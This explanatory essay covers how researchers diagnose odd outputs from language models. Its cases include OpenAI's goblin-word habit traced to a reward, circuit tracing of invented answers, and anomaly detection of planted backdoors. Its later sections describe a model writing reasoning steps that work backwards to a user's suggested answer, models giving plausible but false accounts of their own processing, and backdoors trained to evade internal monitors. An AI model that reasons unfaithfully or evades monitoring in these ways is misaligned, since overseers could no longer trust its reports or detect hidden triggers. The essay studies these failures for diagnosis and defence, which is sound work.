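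A developer who retrains a model because of a kernel bug pays for a training run and still has the bug. The opposite mistake is to suppress a learned habit with an extra instruction instead of retraining. This costs less at first and can work in one product, but the habit remains in the weights and may return in the next product. A patch can also hide evidence of the cause, as Anthropic's workaround for its precision problem did.

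### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's investigation of its models' frequent mentions of goblins shows most of these steps in practice. It began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company decided to count the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

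A few months later GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and a second analysis found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the choices was "Nerdy", whose system prompt told the model to be playful with language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response without it:

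$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the figure does not separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. It also does not separate the effect of the prompt from differences between users, since people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. Sending the same questions with and without the prompt would have removed this second problem.

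To examine the rewards, the company then used Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word. If the words had no effect on the scores, we would expect a figure near 50%.

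Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But an answer with a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Engineers could test whether the goblin itself raised the score by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again. The published percentage also doesn't show how large the scoring advantage was.

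The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not explain why goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions over the course of training in both conditions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same relative proportion. This is what one would expect if training had raised the score of the word everywhere. Adding a constant $c$ to a token's logit multiplies its odds by the same factor in every context:

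$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{c}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In an invented example with $c = 1$, a word's probability would rise from 1% to about 2.7% with the prompt, and from 0.01% to about 0.027% without it. The model would still use the word far more often with the prompt, but both rates would nearly triple.

OpenAI suspects that a loop in its training process then spread the habit. Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. If some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, the next round of fine-tuning teaches the model to mention them more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The variety suggests that the model had learned something closer to "bring in an odd creature" than a preference for one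 word.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5. Employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. If the second analysis had come a few months sooner, the company might not have needed the instruction.

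Much of this evidence is correlational, including the rise after GPT-5.1, the concentration in Nerdy responses and the audit of the rewards. Two later observations come closer to experiments. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often after the company withdrew the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the prompt contributed. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without that prompt, so the habit must be partly in the weights.

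OpenAI reports no controlled retraining, in which engineers would train two copies of the same checkpoint that differ only in the suspect reward. A successful repair would not show that the reward caused the goblins either, because the company changed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data at the same time. The filtering should reduce goblins whatever first caused them.

The company was also investigating itself. It chose which figures to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the audit without the rewards and the training data. They can test one small part, because the company published a command that starts Codex without the instruction about goblins. Comparing Codex with and without the instruction shows what the instruction does and how GPT-5.5 behaves without it, but not which reward was responsible. The explanation is still the most likely one available. It accounts for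 the timing, the concentration and the spread, and in giving it the company blamed its own training process, though for a fairly harmless and funny mistake.

### Explanations that fail on unusual inputs

An explanation of a failure is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. Researchers usually develop and check their explanations on ordinary inputs, which are plentiful. A strange output often comes from an unusual input, and an explanation that works well on ordinary inputs can be wrong for an unusual one.

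Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small networks that had to close brackets in the right order. The task used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep in training. The networks seemed to first compute how deeply nested each position was, then attend to the most recent unmatched bracket at that depth. To study the second step, the researchers replaced the vectors that control attention with simpler versions, a common way to make a network easier to understand.

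With these vectors reduced to as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On arrangements that had not occurred in training, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so someone relying on the simplified network would have predicted errors that the original did not make.

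Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the network attend to a single bracket instead of several, and it matched the original closely except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the original network was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified one did slightly better. The simplification had removed part of what caused the original's errors, so it was misleading about the inputs on which the original failed. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested larger networks, trained to complete code in one programming language, on code in others.

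Explanations can also miss a cause that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on X-rays and on dog photographs after adding an artefact (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class. They tested whether a classifier relied on the artefact by adding it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They classed a classifier as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of those images moved to the artefact's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

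They then tested three kinds of explanation. The first highlights the pixels that influenced an answer, the second measures the influence of a concept that the user specifies, and the third lists the most relevant training images. When the researchers knew which artefact to look for, the first two could detect the tag and the stripes but did much worse with the blur. On images without the artefact, no method conclusively distinguished the faulty classifiers from the normal ones. The highlighting methods also produced false positives, marking an artefact that a normal classifier did not use.

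In a study with 200 people, none of the explanation methods helped participants detect the problem unless the researchers had warned them about possible artefacts. Even with a warning, only the concept method helped, and only with visible artefacts. The famous picture of highlighted snow behind a husky is therefore weaker evidence for such methods, because the people who made it had introduced the snow artefact themselves and knew to look for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disagrees, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown artefacts.

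Both studies are several years old and used small models by today's standards, but their point about method does not depend on model size. An explanation of a strange output needs to be tested on that output or on others like it, and a list of possible causes may omit the real one because whoever wrote it didn't think of it.

### Tracing an invented answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes a method that depends less on guessing the cause correctly in advance. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a language model takes to reach one particular token.

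The researchers first train a second network to imitate parts of the model with features that are easier to interpret. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, they used 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token. They then run the model on a prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed, so that each feature's input is a simple sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

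Here $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to feature $t$. The features never reproduce the model exactly, so the sum also includes error terms that make up the difference. If three features contribute 2, 1 and −0.5, and the error terms contribute 1.5, the total is 4, of which the graph leaves 1.5 unexplained. Finally, the researchers delete the unimportant connections and test the remaining explanation by strengthening or weakening features in the real model.

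In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku invents answers. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. The graph suggested that "can't answer" features are active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress this default, so the model answers "basketball".

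This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known deep learning paper that he did not write. Several "known entity" features were weakly active and partly suppressed the features that would have led to a refusal. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers, who is less famous, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

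The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features enough in the Karpathy prompt, the model refused to answer. But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

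Even a partial explanation like this is useful. The rule "answer if the name is familiar" predicts the model's correct answers, its refusals and its made-up answers, so the false answer about Karpathy comes from the same learned procedure as the true one about Jordan. The rule also predicts new failures, since the model should make up answers to obscure questions more often when the person is famous than when the person is unknown. Anyone with access to the model could test this without looking inside it.

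### The part that the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features missed 21.7% of what they were meant to reproduce, by a standard measure of error. The graphs predicted an intervention's effects fairly well one layer later but much less well after many layers, because the errors build up.

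The method is weakest on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for harmful software written with scrambled letters and random capitals. The model refused it, but almost everything the graph showed for the scrambled words was error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The features had learned to imitate the model on typical text, and they imitated it poorly on this request. Friedman and colleagues had found the same difficulty in small networks.

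Attribution graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces that prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. This kind of copying is probably central to repetition loops, so an ordinary attribution graph would explain very little about them.

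Other researchers can now apply the method to open models with software that Anthropic released, as announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The error terms remain a problem. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that newer techniques have made features easier to interpret but have made no progress on the error term, which may be irreducible.

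### Models' accounts of their own errors

Asking a model why it produced a strange output would be much easier but is unreliable, because models learn to explain themselves separately from learning to do the thing they explain. Lindsey and colleagues show this with the sum 36 + 59. Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another group determines that the answer ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

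The model had presumably learned that explanation from people who describe how they add. The explanation gives a correct method for adding, but not the one the model used. This matters for diagnosis because the two methods can produce different errors. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85. The model's method could also give 105, if its rough estimate came out ten too high, and someone who believed the model's explanation would not expect that error.

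A chain of thought can mislead in the same way. The researchers asked the model for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute unaided, and told it that a person had worked out a particular answer by hand. The model's written steps looked like a calculation, but the graph indicated that it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to an intermediate number that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the steps changed to arrive at the new one. When asked for the square root of 0.64 instead, the model computed the answer and kept to it whatever the person had suggested. These examples were artificial, and the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find.

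*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tests a situation closer to an execution fault by substituting a word in a model's own output and checking whether the model notices. For all 19 models tested, the tokens after the substitution became more surprising by the model's own probabilities, but almost none of the replies stated that a word had been substituted. gpt-oss-20B, which had the largest rise in surprise, remarked on something odd in only 13% of its replies, and Mistral-Small-24B, which had the second-largest rise, did so in 3%. Replies that did address the oddity usually gave a plausible but false explanation.

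The model's probabilities seem to be more informative than its explanations. An engineer who has the probabilities can look for a point where the tokens suddenly become less probable and examine the text around it, without asking the model anything.

### Detecting unusual processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag, rather than fully explain, outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, so that people can investigate them. These outputs may look normal. For instance, a classifier might label a photograph "aeroplane" because of the wings, or because of a small checkerboard that an attacker trained it to associate with aeroplanes. Such a hidden trigger is called a backdoor.

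The method of Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, starts from a set of trusted examples on which the model works normally. The software changes the model's weights slightly, many times over, and records how the loss on each example goes up and down. If two photographs both depend on the model's detection of wings, a change that disturbs this detection should affect both of them. A photograph that depends on the checkerboard should react to different changes. The score for a new input $x$ is the average correlation with the trusted examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

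$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big[\,\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\,\big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the altered weights, $\ell$ for the loss and $\hat y$ for the model's own answer, so the method does not require the right answer for $x$. A low score means that no trusted example accounts well for the output.

On image classifiers with backdoors, the method achieved an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. A perfect defence scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. These classifiers had learned their backdoors from training sets in which 5% of the images were poisoned. With only 0.1% poisoned, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. (Part of that fall may be unavoidable, since a backdoor that hardly works leaves little for a defence to remove.)

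The results on language models were stronger. In one test, a model gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Given a random triggered prompt and a random ordinary one, the method ranked the triggered one as more suspicious 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative. In another test, the researchers had trained the model so that detectors that read its internal numbers would miss the backdoor. Their method still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, because it does not rely on those numbers.

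These tests use backdoors that researchers planted, and strange outputs in ordinary models may look different. Keenan and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that the method also separates adversarial examples and unfamiliar images from normal ones. It takes more computation than methods that run the model once, so they suggest it as a second check on outputs flagged by a detector that needs less. It also needs trusted examples where people are confident of the process as well as the answer, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm.

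The choice of threshold matters a lot when failures are rare. Suppose four outputs in 10,000 are anomalous and the threshold wrongly flags 5% of normal outputs, a rate the researchers mention as an example. A million outputs would then produce about 50,000 false alarms and at most 400 real ones, so more than 99% of the alarms would be false. A second check with independent errors would help, but someone would still have to examine the remaining alarms.

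The method may also miss strange outputs that come from a model's normal way of working. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, its classification of every trusted wolf photograph depends on snow too, so a husky in snow should correlate with those photographs rather well. The detector would not flag the wrong answer, because nothing unusual happened inside the network. The same probably applies to the invented paper by Karpathy and to the goblins. An alarm suggests that an output departed from the model's usual procedure, but a wrong answer that raises no alarm may come from that procedure.
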